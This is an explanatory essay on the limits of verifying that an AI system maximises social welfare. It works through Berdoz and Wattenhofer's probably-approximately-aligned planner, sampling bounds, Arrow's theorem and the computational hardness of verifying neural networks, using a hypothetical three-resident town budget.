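# The limits of verifying that an AI system serves social welfare when people's utilities are unknown or disputed

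## What it means to align an AI system with a society's welfare

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human goals. Definitions of it often leave open whose goals these are. One answer, from welfare economics (the study of how well off a whole society is), is that they are everyone's. Under this approach, each person is assigned a number for how good each outcome is for them, a formula combines the numbers, and a system counts as aligned if its actions make the combined score as high as possible. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) proposes a definition of this kind for an AI system that would set tax rates and public spending, and calls for checking the system against it before anyone hands over that power. The check requires everyone's numbers, but most of them are unknown, and people disagree about what they should measure.

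Suppose a town lets an AI system decide how much of its yearly budget goes to roads, the library, the police and buses. What would show that the system serves the town?

In a loosely similar case in June 2026, Mike Norris, the mayor of Palm Coast, Florida, emailed two senior officials a framework for sweeping budget cuts that he had generated with AI, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework*. The city faced losing a large part of its property tax revenue. The draft listed the "core" services that should get money first, starting with the police. Norris warned that it didn't account for the city's stormwater fee. FlaglerLive's *Why I Reject Mayor Norris's Flawed, AI-Generated Austerity Budget Proposal* reproduces a longer list of complaints from Theresa Pontieri, a council member. For instance, the draft proposed merging finance with procurement,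 which Palm Coast had already done.

Anyone who knows the city can catch mistakes like that. But a better system could get every fee and department right and still put the police first. The city's accounts won't show whether that ranking is good for the residents. Somebody has to find out what the residents want or need, and then decide what to do when they want different things.

### The operator and everyone else

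A town's AI system could satisfy the mayor and still serve the town badly. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or body that runs it, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

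Their examples show the difference. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The program still produces biased decisions because it picks up on names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted didn't want those decisions. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wanted but harms other people. Economists call this an externality, meaning an effect on someone who never agreed to it and gets no compensation.

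A mayor in the town who mainly wants re-election might get a directly aligned system that spends heavily in the few neighbourhoods where votes are close. An altruistic mayor would be better, but only to a degree. Korinek and Balwit observe that an altruist who misunderstands society's preferences becomes a dictator if no democratic process corrects the mistake.

They also describe an ideal case, in which society has a complete ranking of all the choices and runs the system itself. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, with society as the operator. They think this is unachievable in practice because people disagree, so they focus instead on choices where people generally agree, such as saving lives. A town budget has few such choices, since most of it involves trade-offs like whether to spend on roads or libraries.

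### Three residents and three budgets

Economists usually start from a person's preferences, which rank the possible outcomes. A utility function assigns numbers to the outcomes, with higher numbers for those the person likes better. (Some writers instead use the numbers to measure how good an outcome is for the person, which may differ from how much the person likes it.) Korinek and Balwit note that for a utility function to represent someone's preferences, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and the preferences must not be circular, as they would be if the person preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is also a technical condition called continuity. Someone who judges budgets by the risk of death alone, and considers money only to break exact ties, has a clear ranking that no utility function can represent.

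A hypothetical town has three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three draft budgets. X resurfaces the roads, Y extends the library's hours and Z adds a bus line. Each resident's utility from each budget is an invented number from 0 to 10.

| | X (roads) | Y (library) | Z (buses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers in a row can be read as ordinal or cardinal. If they are ordinal, only their order has meaning. Ana likes X best, then Y, then Z, and 100, 5 and 1 would represent the same ranking. If they are cardinal, the relative sizes of the gaps also have meaning. Ana then gains as much from moving from Z to Y as from Y to X, because both gaps are 4.

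Comparing numbers down a column requires a further assumption. Claiming that Ana is better off under X than Ben is, or that her gain outweighs his loss, requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, which the separate rows don't justify whether we read them as ordinal or cardinal. For now, we assume that a point means the same for all three people.

With that assumption in place, a social welfare function can turn each column into a single score for the town. (The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same phrase for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking, and proved that no such rule can satisfy a short list of mild conditions.)

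The simplest social welfare function is the sum of everyone's utilities, also known as the utilitarian or Benthamite function. X scores 17, Y 15 and Z 12, so the town should resurface its roads. Another is the minimum, which economists call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. It scores each budget by the utility of the person who does worst under it. X scores 3, which is Ben's utility, Y scores 4 and Z scores 1, so by this function the town should extend the library's hours.

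A third option is to multiply the utilities. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 each and another gives them 9 and 1. Both sums are 10, but the products are 25 and 9, so the product favours the equal split. The product depends on proportional changes, so raising one person from 1 to 2 makes up for lowering another from 8 to 4. If anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero, however well the others do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the average, the product and the minimum as cases of one formula, so a designer can choose among them by changing a parameter.

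Someone has to choose how to combine people's utilities. A system built to maximise the sum and another built to maximise the minimum could each pass its own check and still give the town different budgets. Measuring Ana, Ben and Chloe's utilities more carefully would not help, since both systems already have the same numbers. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make the same point about weights. A planner who gives poorer residents extra weight when averaging utilities is plainly making a value judgement, but so is one who weights everyone equally. Rosenfeld and Xu extend this to ordinary machine learning, where a developer who maximises average accuracy has taken a position on how to distribute correct predictions, usually without noticing.

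### Testing and verification

In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) tested language models on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. They had three open models from 2024 act as social planner in 24 cases, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They compared the total utility of each model's chosen projects with the total achieved by a standard algorithm, which keeps adding the project with the most utility per dollar. The models averaged 67% of the algorithm's total when they saw the votes and 68% when they saw only the voters' age, sex and education. Damle and Faltings see promise in the second figure, but it could equally mean that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them.

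In this test, "utility" means the number of approvals. A voter who would be thrilled by a new clinic adds no more than one who vaguely likes the idea. Damle and Faltings also give a second definition, under which voters get more utility from approved projects that cost more, and this can change which budget is best. The test therefore assumes an answer to what serves the voters.

The same thing happens more visibly in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 language models handed out tasks to a simulated community of 12 smaller models. More tasks counted as more welfare for the recipient. The score multiplies efficiency (successes relative to cost) by equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality). Grok 4 came sixteenth on this score, but it would have come second on equality alone and last on efficiency alone. Handing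 out tasks at random outscored 15 of the 20 models, which is either evidence that the models did badly or a reason to doubt the formula. Shi and colleagues sensibly chose to multiply the two measures so that no model could score well by ignoring one of them, but they could have chosen a different formula.

Even if everyone accepted the formula, testing could not fully verify the system, because tests can miss failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Conditions also change. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely and then meet human drivers who have learned to push in front of it. Similarly, a budget system's good results over ten ordinary years provide little evidence of how it would perform if the property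 tax disappeared.

Verification, the more ambitious alternative, means establishing before deployment, under stated assumptions, that a system meets a criterion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it among the field's research programmes, under systems that meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that a government needs this kind of assurance because a single bad decision could outweigh all the benefits of using the system. They knew of no existing measure of alignment that provided it.

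Dalrymple and colleagues describe three parts of such a guarantee. A world model predicts what the system's actions would do, a specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the chance of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and the specification, so if either is wrong, the system can cause unacceptable effects even when the proof is valid. They add that the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. For a bridge, that might mean agreeing on a tolerable rate of collapse, but if the specification is "maximise the town's welfare", people have to settle much more.

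### Unknown utilities and disputed ones

Whether an AI system serves a society's welfare can remain unsettled for two reasons. The first is missing information. Ben's utility for the bus line may be unknown because nobody has asked him or because he hasn't thought about it, and a survey might fill that gap, at a price. The second is that residents may disagree about what belongs in the table, such as whether Chloe's row should record what she wants or what would be good for her, and whether a commuter who uses the roads but lives elsewhere should have a row. More data about Chloe and the commuter would not resolve these disagreements.

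Baum (2020) sorts the decisions that any such design has to make into three: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). Different decisions give different results, and he concludes that there is no single aggregate ethical view of society for an AI system to follow. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (a different Baum), go further and argue that combining everyone's views cannot replace moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often where they are hard to notice. The choice between the sum and the minimum, for example, looks like arithmetic but decides whether the roads or the library get the money.

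### Learning preferences from comparisons

AI developers rely on the fact that most people can say which of two options they prefer, even though few can say whether a bus line is worth a 5 or a 6 to them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. From many of these choices, developers fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts how desirable a response is, including responses that nobody has judged. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Each response gets a single score that applies to everybody. This has worked well on tasks where the judges largely agree. When they disagree, fitting the score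 also settles their disagreement, so the paper treats it as a form of preference aggregation, whether or not the developers intended that.

Developers usually relate scores to picks with the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has score a and option B has score b, the model puts the probability that a person picks A at 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of three points about 95%. (These points are unrelated to the 0–10 scale of the table.) To fit the model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. If there are only two options and 73% of people choose A, A's fitted score is about one point higher than B's. The model treats the other 27% of picks as noise around a shared scale, although some of those people may prefer B.

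### What a verifier has to establish

Verifying that the budget system serves the town, as judged by a social welfare function, requires five tasks.

1. Define utility. The verifier must say whether the numbers stand for what residents want, what they would want if they knew more, or how well their lives go.
2. Compare it. Ana's points and Ben's points need a common scale, or at least enough of one for the chosen formula to make sense.
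3. Elicit it. The numbers have to come from residents, through votes, surveys, comparisons or behaviour, and residents who know what the answers are for may shade them.
4. Combine it. Someone has to choose the sum, the product, the minimum or another formula, and the weights.
5. Predict outcomes. Residents care about what a budget does to their streets and their commute, so the verifier needs a world model good enough to say what each budget would lead to.

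Until then, the verifier cannot check whether the system's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation, picks the budget with the highest score. The five tasks also depend on one another. For example, Berdoz and Wattenhofer would ask a sample of a society's members how satisfied they would be in each of its predicted future states. If the predictions are wrong, the members' honest answers will be about futures that won't happen.

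## A mathematical guarantee of welfare alignment and what it requires

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a system can be guaranteed to achieve near-maximal welfare if it has a good enough world model and can ask enough people. The guarantee comes from the system's design rather than from testing. They describe a planner, a procedure that chooses actions by simulating their consequences, and prove that any planner with this design comes within a set tolerance of the best possible policy. The proof also gives formulas for calculating how accurate the model must be and how many people the planner must ask.

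### Welfare over many years

A town that puts off road repairs to fund the library faces a harder choice the following year. Berdoz and Wattenhofer represent such linked choices with a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and the action. In the town, an action would be a year's budget, and a state would include the condition of the roads, the town's savings and the circumstances of every resident. Each action earns a reward, a number that the system is designed to accumulate. In their version, the social Markov decision process, the reward is the welfare of the next state, averaged over all the states that might follow the action.

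They score the welfare of a state with a power mean. For N people with utilities u₁ to u_N, the formula is

W_q = [(u₁^q + … + u_N^q) / N]^(1/q)

The designer chooses q. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks budgets exactly as the sum does. The formula breaks down at q = 0, where they use the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product) instead. As q falls further, low utilities pull the score down more and more, until at q = −∞ only the lowest one counts. Ana, Ben and Chloe's invented utilities give these scores:

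| | X (roads) | Y (library) | Z (buses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (average) | 5.67 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| q = 0 (geometric mean) | 5.13 | 4.93 | 3.11 |
| q = −1 (harmonic mean) | 4.66 | 4.86 | 2.20 |
| q = −∞ (minimum) | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The roads rank first at q = 1 and q = 0, and the library ranks first at q = −1 and q = −∞. The ranking switches somewhere between −0.4 and −0.5. Choosing between those two values therefore determines which budget the town gets, though few people have a view on which is right.

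Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify the power mean by imposing five conditions on any rule that turns people's utilities into a social ranking. The rule must work for every possible set of utilities, ignore differences in the numbers that carry no meaning, rank any two states without regard to a third, follow unanimous preferences, and treat all people alike. They cite earlier theorems showing that, with some small technical assumptions, every rule that meets these conditions ranks states by a power mean, apart from how it breaks ties. The values of q that the designer can choose depend on how far people's utilities are comparable.

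When welfare is added up over time, later years count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first year's welfare counts in full, the second year's counts 90%, the third year's 81%, and so on forever. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. If utilities run from 1 to 10, a policy's total therefore lies between 10 and 100, and a town whose average utility stays at 6 has a total of 60. The expected future discounted welfare of a policy is the average of this total over the ways the future might go if the system follows the policy.

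### What the guarantee promises

By Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, an agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise expected future discounted welfare. That is too much to ask of a planner that works from samples and an imperfect model, so they relax it. A policy is probably approximately aligned, with tolerances ε and δ, if from any given state the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

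welfare of this policy ≥ welfare of the best policy − ε

The name follows "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that uses the same two tolerances to define when a machine has learned something. ε is the shortfall that the town agrees to accept. The planner relies on random samples of people and of simulated futures, and δ caps the risk that an unlucky sample misleads it. The guarantee can also be proved with δ = 0, but ε must then include the average damage from unlucky samples.

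An ε of 5 on the scale from 10 to 100 equals half a point of average utility every year. Everyone could be slightly worse off than they might have been, or one resident in 18 could drop from 10 to 1 and stay there while the others lose nothing, since a loss of 9 points spread over 18 people averages half a point. The guarantee treats these two cases as equal if the town has chosen average utility as its measure of welfare.

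The benchmark is the best policy the available actions allow. If the council lets the system choose only between two bad budgets, a perfectly aligned system will pick the less bad one.

### How the planner chooses

Each time it has to act, the planner goes through these steps:

1. For each available action, draw K possible next states from the world model.
2. Ask n randomly chosen members of society, the assessors, how satisfied they would be in each of those states.
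3. Combine the answers for each state using W_q, then average over the K states. This estimates the action's immediate welfare.
4. Look ahead. Draw C more next states and repeat the procedure from each of them, trying every action there and keeping the best, until the simulation is H steps deep. Multiply the value of this future by γ and add it to the immediate welfare.
5. Take the action with the highest total.

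Suppose the planner looks two years ahead (all numbers are invented). The roads budget scores 5.67 in its first year but uses up the town's savings, so the best budget that could follow it scores only 4. The library budget scores 5, as does its best successor. With the second year weighted by 0.9, the totals are 5.67 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.27 for the roads and 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 for the library, so the planner extends the library's hours.

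The design adapts sparse sampling, an older planning algorithm by Kearns and colleagues that assumes the true probabilities and rewards are known. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner instead has only a model of the world and a sample of the people, and most of the proof tracks how the errors from these two sources add up.

### How accurate the predictions must be

The planner simulates futures using the model's probabilities, whereas the town will live with the real ones. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by the model's probability, then average over the outcomes using the true probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the model is exactly right. They let d stand for the largest such gap over all states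 and actions, and their theorem requires

d < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

where ΔU is the highest possible utility minus the lowest.

With utilities from 1 to 10, ΔU is 9. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 5, on a welfare range of 90. The top of the fraction is 25 × 0.000001 and the bottom is 8 × 81 = 648, so d must be below about 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. (This figure and the others in the example are arithmetic from their formulas.)

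To illustrate that number, suppose the town's only uncertainty is whether it will win a state grant, and the true chance is exactly 50%. The model's estimate would have to fall between 49.986% and 50.014%. Estimating a frequency with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points takes about 13 million independent observations, and a town passes only one budget a year.

The sixth power arises because errors compound. A slightly wrong prediction distorts the estimate of next year's welfare a little, but it distorts the estimate of everything after that by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much, which is 10 times here. These distortions accumulate over the steps of the look-ahead, which can multiply them by 10 again. The planner then acts on the distorted estimates year after year, which can add another factor of 10. The shortfall from a wrong model can therefore reach ΔU√(8d)/(1 − γ)³, and solving for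 d squares the combined factor of 1,000, giving the sixth power. A more patient planner needs a much more accurate model. If γ rises to 0.99 and ε stays the same share of the total range, d has to be 10,000 times smaller.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect that in most realistic settings the available knowledge will fix d, and the formula then gives the smallest ε that anyone can guarantee. If the model misjudges the grant by a quarter of a percentage point, which would be excellent by ordinary forecasting standards, the smallest ε in the example is 90. This is the entire range, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

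If a model gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, d is infinite and the model fails the condition. A budget model that left out the possibility of losing the property tax would fail this way, however well it predicted everything else. This is partly a quirk of the measure, since leaving out an outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance would also make d infinite. But d is a maximum over every state and action, including states the town has never been in, and measuring it exactly requires already knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge this and suggest using a conservative estimate.

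A conservative estimate is hard to get when the system's own decisions affect the evidence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work on predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). If a town sends more police to an area, officers observe more crime there, and a model trained on those observations leads the town to send still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the recorded crime is accurate wherever the police go. A budget system that funds the police and then learns from police statistics could have the same problem even though its data would look fine.

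### How many people the planner must ask

Suppose someone solves all these problems and the world model is nearly perfect. The country has 100 million people, the planner chooses between two actions, the welfare function is the average, δ is 5%, and the rest is as before. How many people must the planner ask?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof divides the tolerance equally among four sources of error: the sample of people, the sample of next states, the sample of later futures, and the point where the look-ahead stops. After allowing for the compounding, each source gets (1 − γ)²ε/8 = 0.00625 points on the utility scale. To keep the last error that small, the planner must look H = 70 steps ahead. The formula for K, the number of next states to simulate for each action, then gives about 2.8 billion. (K also depends weakly on how many future decisions the proof covers, set to 200 here.) For the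 average, the number of assessors must be at least

n = N / (1 + N/(2K))

which comes to about 98 million of the 100 million. In a town of 100,000, the planner could leave out one person.

This is far more than an ordinary survey needs. By a standard bound, about 15,000 random people from a population of any size are enough to estimate the average satisfaction with one state to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence. Some of the difference comes from precision, because estimating one average to within 0.00625 points takes about 3.8 million people. The rest comes from the number of estimates, because the proof requires all of the planner's estimates to be accurate at once across a huge tree of simulated futures.

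Loosening the tolerance to an ε of 45 would let the system lose half of the entire welfare range, and the formula would still give about 27 million people. Requiring much higher confidence, by cutting δ from 5% to one in a million, raises K by less than 1%.

The tree is a bigger obstacle than the survey. With these settings, the planner would have to simulate more than 10⁸⁰⁰ states to pass one budget, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy "computable", meaning that the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible states. They say they haven't yet tried to make it efficient.

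These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a planner that falls short of them may still do well. For instance, if one budget beats the other by 3 points in every plausible future, a crude model and a few hundred residents would be enough to identify the better one. The bounds are large because they cover the worst case, in which the options are nearly tied and the errors all push the same way, and because the proof assumes nothing about how utilities vary across the population. A better planner or a tighter proof could reduce the 98 million, perhaps substantially, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest some ways to do this. They are less hopeful about the world model, since a more efficient planner would still need accurate predictions. They doubt that policies like this could be a primary tool for social decisions, because such a policy would only maximise what they call "a dubious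 approximation of social welfare". They propose a weaker guarantee, which only rules out actions that could lead to disaster.

### Why a sample cannot certify the minimum

The theorem covers every finite value of q but not the minimum. If a survey misses one person, the average barely changes, but the minimum may depend entirely on that person.

Suppose the planner can ask only two of the town's three residents and scores each budget by the lower of their two answers. If it asks Ana and Ben, the library wins; if it asks Ana and Chloe, the roads win; and if it asks Ben and Chloe, the buses win, each with a score of 5. Each pair leads to a different budget, and only Ana and Ben's answers lead to the same budget as asking all three residents.

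If one person is worse off than everyone else, a random sample of n people out of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N. A poll of 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 would miss them 99% of the time. To be 95% sure of including them, the planner has to ask 95% of the population. No statistical method can avoid this unless the verifier knows something about how utilities vary. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude the minimum from their theorems for this reason.

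Formulas between the average and the minimum also require sample sizes in between. According to the paper's bounds, estimating the welfare of one state to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence takes at most about 15,000 people for the average, 100,000 for the geometric mean and 6 million for the harmonic mean, if the population is very large. The last figure may well be far too high, but the increase makes sense because the more weight a formula gives to people who are doing badly, the more it matters whether the sample includes them.

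A town could try to avoid this problem by scoring each budget by the average welfare of its worst-off tenth of residents, which a random sample can estimate. But in a large town, a single resident in desperate trouble would barely affect that score, and the purpose of using the minimum is to protect that resident. The town could instead look for the worst-off person where it expects to find them, such as on streets that flood. The result would then depend on the town being right about who is worst off.

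### What the proof takes for granted

Even with a perfect model and a complete survey, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the people, most of which Berdoz and Wattenhofer state plainly.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population and everyone's utilities stay the same forever. In the example, the planner looks 70 years ahead. Over that time most of the residents will die or move away, and people who weren't born when the system took over will live with its decisions. The residents who stay will change their minds, some of them because of what the system did. A new bus line might attract people who like buses, and someone who never cared about the library might come to love it after a year of longer hours. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system's actions alter the values by which people judge it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that their assumption is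 open to challenge, but say it isn't clear how to model evolving preferences.

The guarantee also takes the welfare function as given, although residents may disagree about q. Suppose the hypothetical town faces the same three budgets, with the same utilities, every year. If welfare is the average utility, choosing the roads every year maximises it, so the shortfall is zero. If welfare is the minimum utility, the same policy totals 30, while choosing the library would total 40. The shortfall is then 10, twice the tolerance in the example.

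The planner also treats whatever the assessors report as their true utility. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention incentive compatibility, the property that nobody gains by misreporting, but they don't require it, so a resident who exaggerates can push the planner towards a favourite budget.

The least realistic assumption may be that people can judge whole social states. An assessor must rate a complete description of the town, including everyone's circumstances, rather than a single change such as longer library hours. Each description covers a simulated year that may be decades away, and the assessor must rate billions of them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a limitation and suggest a version in which people see only part of the state. In practice, residents would probably get a summary written by a person or a system, and anything it left out could not affect their ratings.

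### Limits that remain when every utility is known

Because the proof covers every state, nobody has to check the planner's choices one by one. But the planner needs too much computation to be useful in practice, so a real town would use something that needs less, most likely a trained neural network. The town would then need to verify that the network chooses good budgets. Computer science places limits on that check, and they would remain even if the verifier had a complete and correct table of everyone's utilities.

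Großmann collects several of these limits in arguing that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. The broadest is Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever propose closing the fire service. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, proposes closing the fire service. We could then find out whether P ever finishes by running the checker on the new program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

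This rules out a checker that works on all programs, but a town only needs to verify one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be verified in principle, though doing so may take impractically long. Melo and colleagues (2025) had argued that restricting AI systems to finite ones that always halt removes the problem. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the problem returns when a system rewrites itself, because the guarantee must then cover whichever system it turns into next, and a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general procedure for all finite cases. This is a good reply for systems that modify themselves freely, but a town could avoid the difficulty by freezing the version it has verified and verifying each update from scratch, if that is practical.

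Whether that is practical depends on the second kind of limit, how long a check takes. Many neural networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a method for verifying such networks. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids going through them all by first solving the rest of the problem without deciding which units are on, which often shows that a given unit can only be on, or only off. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same group, reports that this was enough to verify various properties of 45 networks with 300 units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance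 system for drones.

Modern language models are far larger and use a different design, the transformer. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer that answers yes or no ever answers yes (for example, whether a budget system ever approves an illegal budget). Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time to decide this grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size N, like 2^(2^N). Small transformers can encode enormous counters, so the shortest input that gets a yes may be astronomically long, and a tester who tries only inputs of ordinary length would then never find it.

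It is less clear how much this matters for real systems. Deployed models cap the length of their inputs, so a yes that appears only on an astronomically long input does no harm. The proof also uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the parts of its input to each other, and doesn't settle how far the succinctness results apply to the usual form. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify. They report that practical tools have made substantial progress on simpler networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

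Two papers apply results of this kind to alignment. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, the simpler kind that Reluplex handles, and undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that each of five barriers shows alignment to be impossible, even with a small allowance for error. One barrier is that verifying a demanding safety requirement can be coNP-complete. A single bad decision is enough to prove a system unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a safe system makes none.

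That conclusion goes too far, because a worst-case result means only that any efficient checker will fail on some systems. The system a town wants to use may not be one of them, and engineers could build it to be easy to check. Großmann, who is not optimistic about alignment, concedes this about the computational results. He also points out that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases, so the worst case is the right one to study for such a guarantee. Both points seem correct. The results are a strong reason to doubt that a tool could certify whatever system a town chooses, but they give little reason to think that nobody can verify a system designed to be checked.

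Solving the computational problem would not solve the problem of unknown utilities. Suppose the town's system is a three-line program that chooses the roads budget every year, so anyone can verify in seconds what it will do in every possible situation. It maximises the sum of the residents' utilities if Ben's utility from the roads is 3 but not if it is 0, and no computation on the program can show which number is correct.

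## Why utilities must be comparable between people

Even if the verifier knew everything about Ben's preferences, it couldn't tell from them that his utility from the roads is 3 rather than 0 or 300. Preferences determine only some features of a utility function, and the sum of several people's utilities also depends on the others.

### What a person's choices reveal

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from choices between lotteries. Ben likes the library budget best, then the buses, then the roads. Call his utility from the library 1 and from the roads 0, and offer him either the buses for certain or a lottery that gives him the library with probability p and the roads otherwise. If he is indifferent when p is two-thirds, his utility from the buses is 2/3. Provided that his choices are consistent in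 certain ways, he will always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. (Incommensurable values break these conditions, since someone who can't rank two options has no p to report.)

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. The numbers in the table (6 for the library, 5 for the buses and 3 for the roads) fit the same choices, and so would 600, 500 and 300. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that we can multiply a person's utilities by any positive number and add any number to them without changing the preferences they represent. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly use different numbers for the same temperatures.

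Rescaling one person's utilities can change which option has the highest sum. If we double Ben's utilities, the library comes first with 21, against 20 for the roads and 17 for the buses. If we instead multiply Chloe's by seven, the buses come first with 48, against 47 for the roads and 39 for the library. Choosing the option with the highest minimum utility has a similar problem. Adding 5 to each of Ben's utilities raises the minimum under the roads from 3 to 5, so the roads replace the library as the option with the highest minimum.

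We could try to treat everyone alike by stretching each person's utilities so that their worst budget gets 0 and their best gets 1:

| | X (roads) | Y (library) | Z (buses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

The buses now have the highest sum instead of the lowest, although all three residents would make the same choices as before. The budget with the highest total utility is undefined until somebody decides how one person's scale relates to another's.

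### Arrow's theorem

If the town uses only the residents' rankings to avoid the question of scales, majority voting does not produce a winner. Ana ranks the roads first, then the library, then the buses. Ben's order is library, buses, roads, and Chloe's is buses, roads, library. Ana and Chloe prefer the roads to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the buses, and Ben and Chloe prefer the buses to the roads. The majority preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to another.

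In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every other rule has some failing of its own. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, describes the conditions that Arrow wanted a rule to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain.** Whatever the individual rankings are, the rule turns them into a complete social ranking without circles.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
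- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule can meet all four.

The proof begins with the whole town, which gets its way on every pair of budgets because of unanimity. It then shows that any group of two or more people that always gets its way contains a smaller group that does too. Suppose Ana and Ben together always win against Chloe. They both prefer the library to the buses, so the rule ranks the library above the buses. If it also ranks the roads above the buses, Ana has overruled Ben and Chloe, who both prefer the buses to the roads. If it doesn't, the roads rank no higher than the buses and therefore below the library, so Ben has overruled Ana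 and Chloe, who both prefer the roads to the library. Either way, one person has overruled everybody else on one pair of budgets. By independence, that person will win on that pair whenever the others oppose them.

This power then spreads to other pairs. Suppose Ana always wins when she alone prefers the roads to the buses. Suppose also that she ranks the roads first, the buses second and the library third, while Ben and Chloe put the buses first. The roads beat the buses because Ana wins on that pair, and the buses beat the library because everyone prefers them. The roads therefore beat the library, however Ben and Chloe rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make Ana a dictator. In a larger town, the group keeps shrinking until one person is left.

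### Cardinal utility alone is no way out

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if we know how strongly each person feels, and not only how they rank the options, as long as we can't compare those strengths between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

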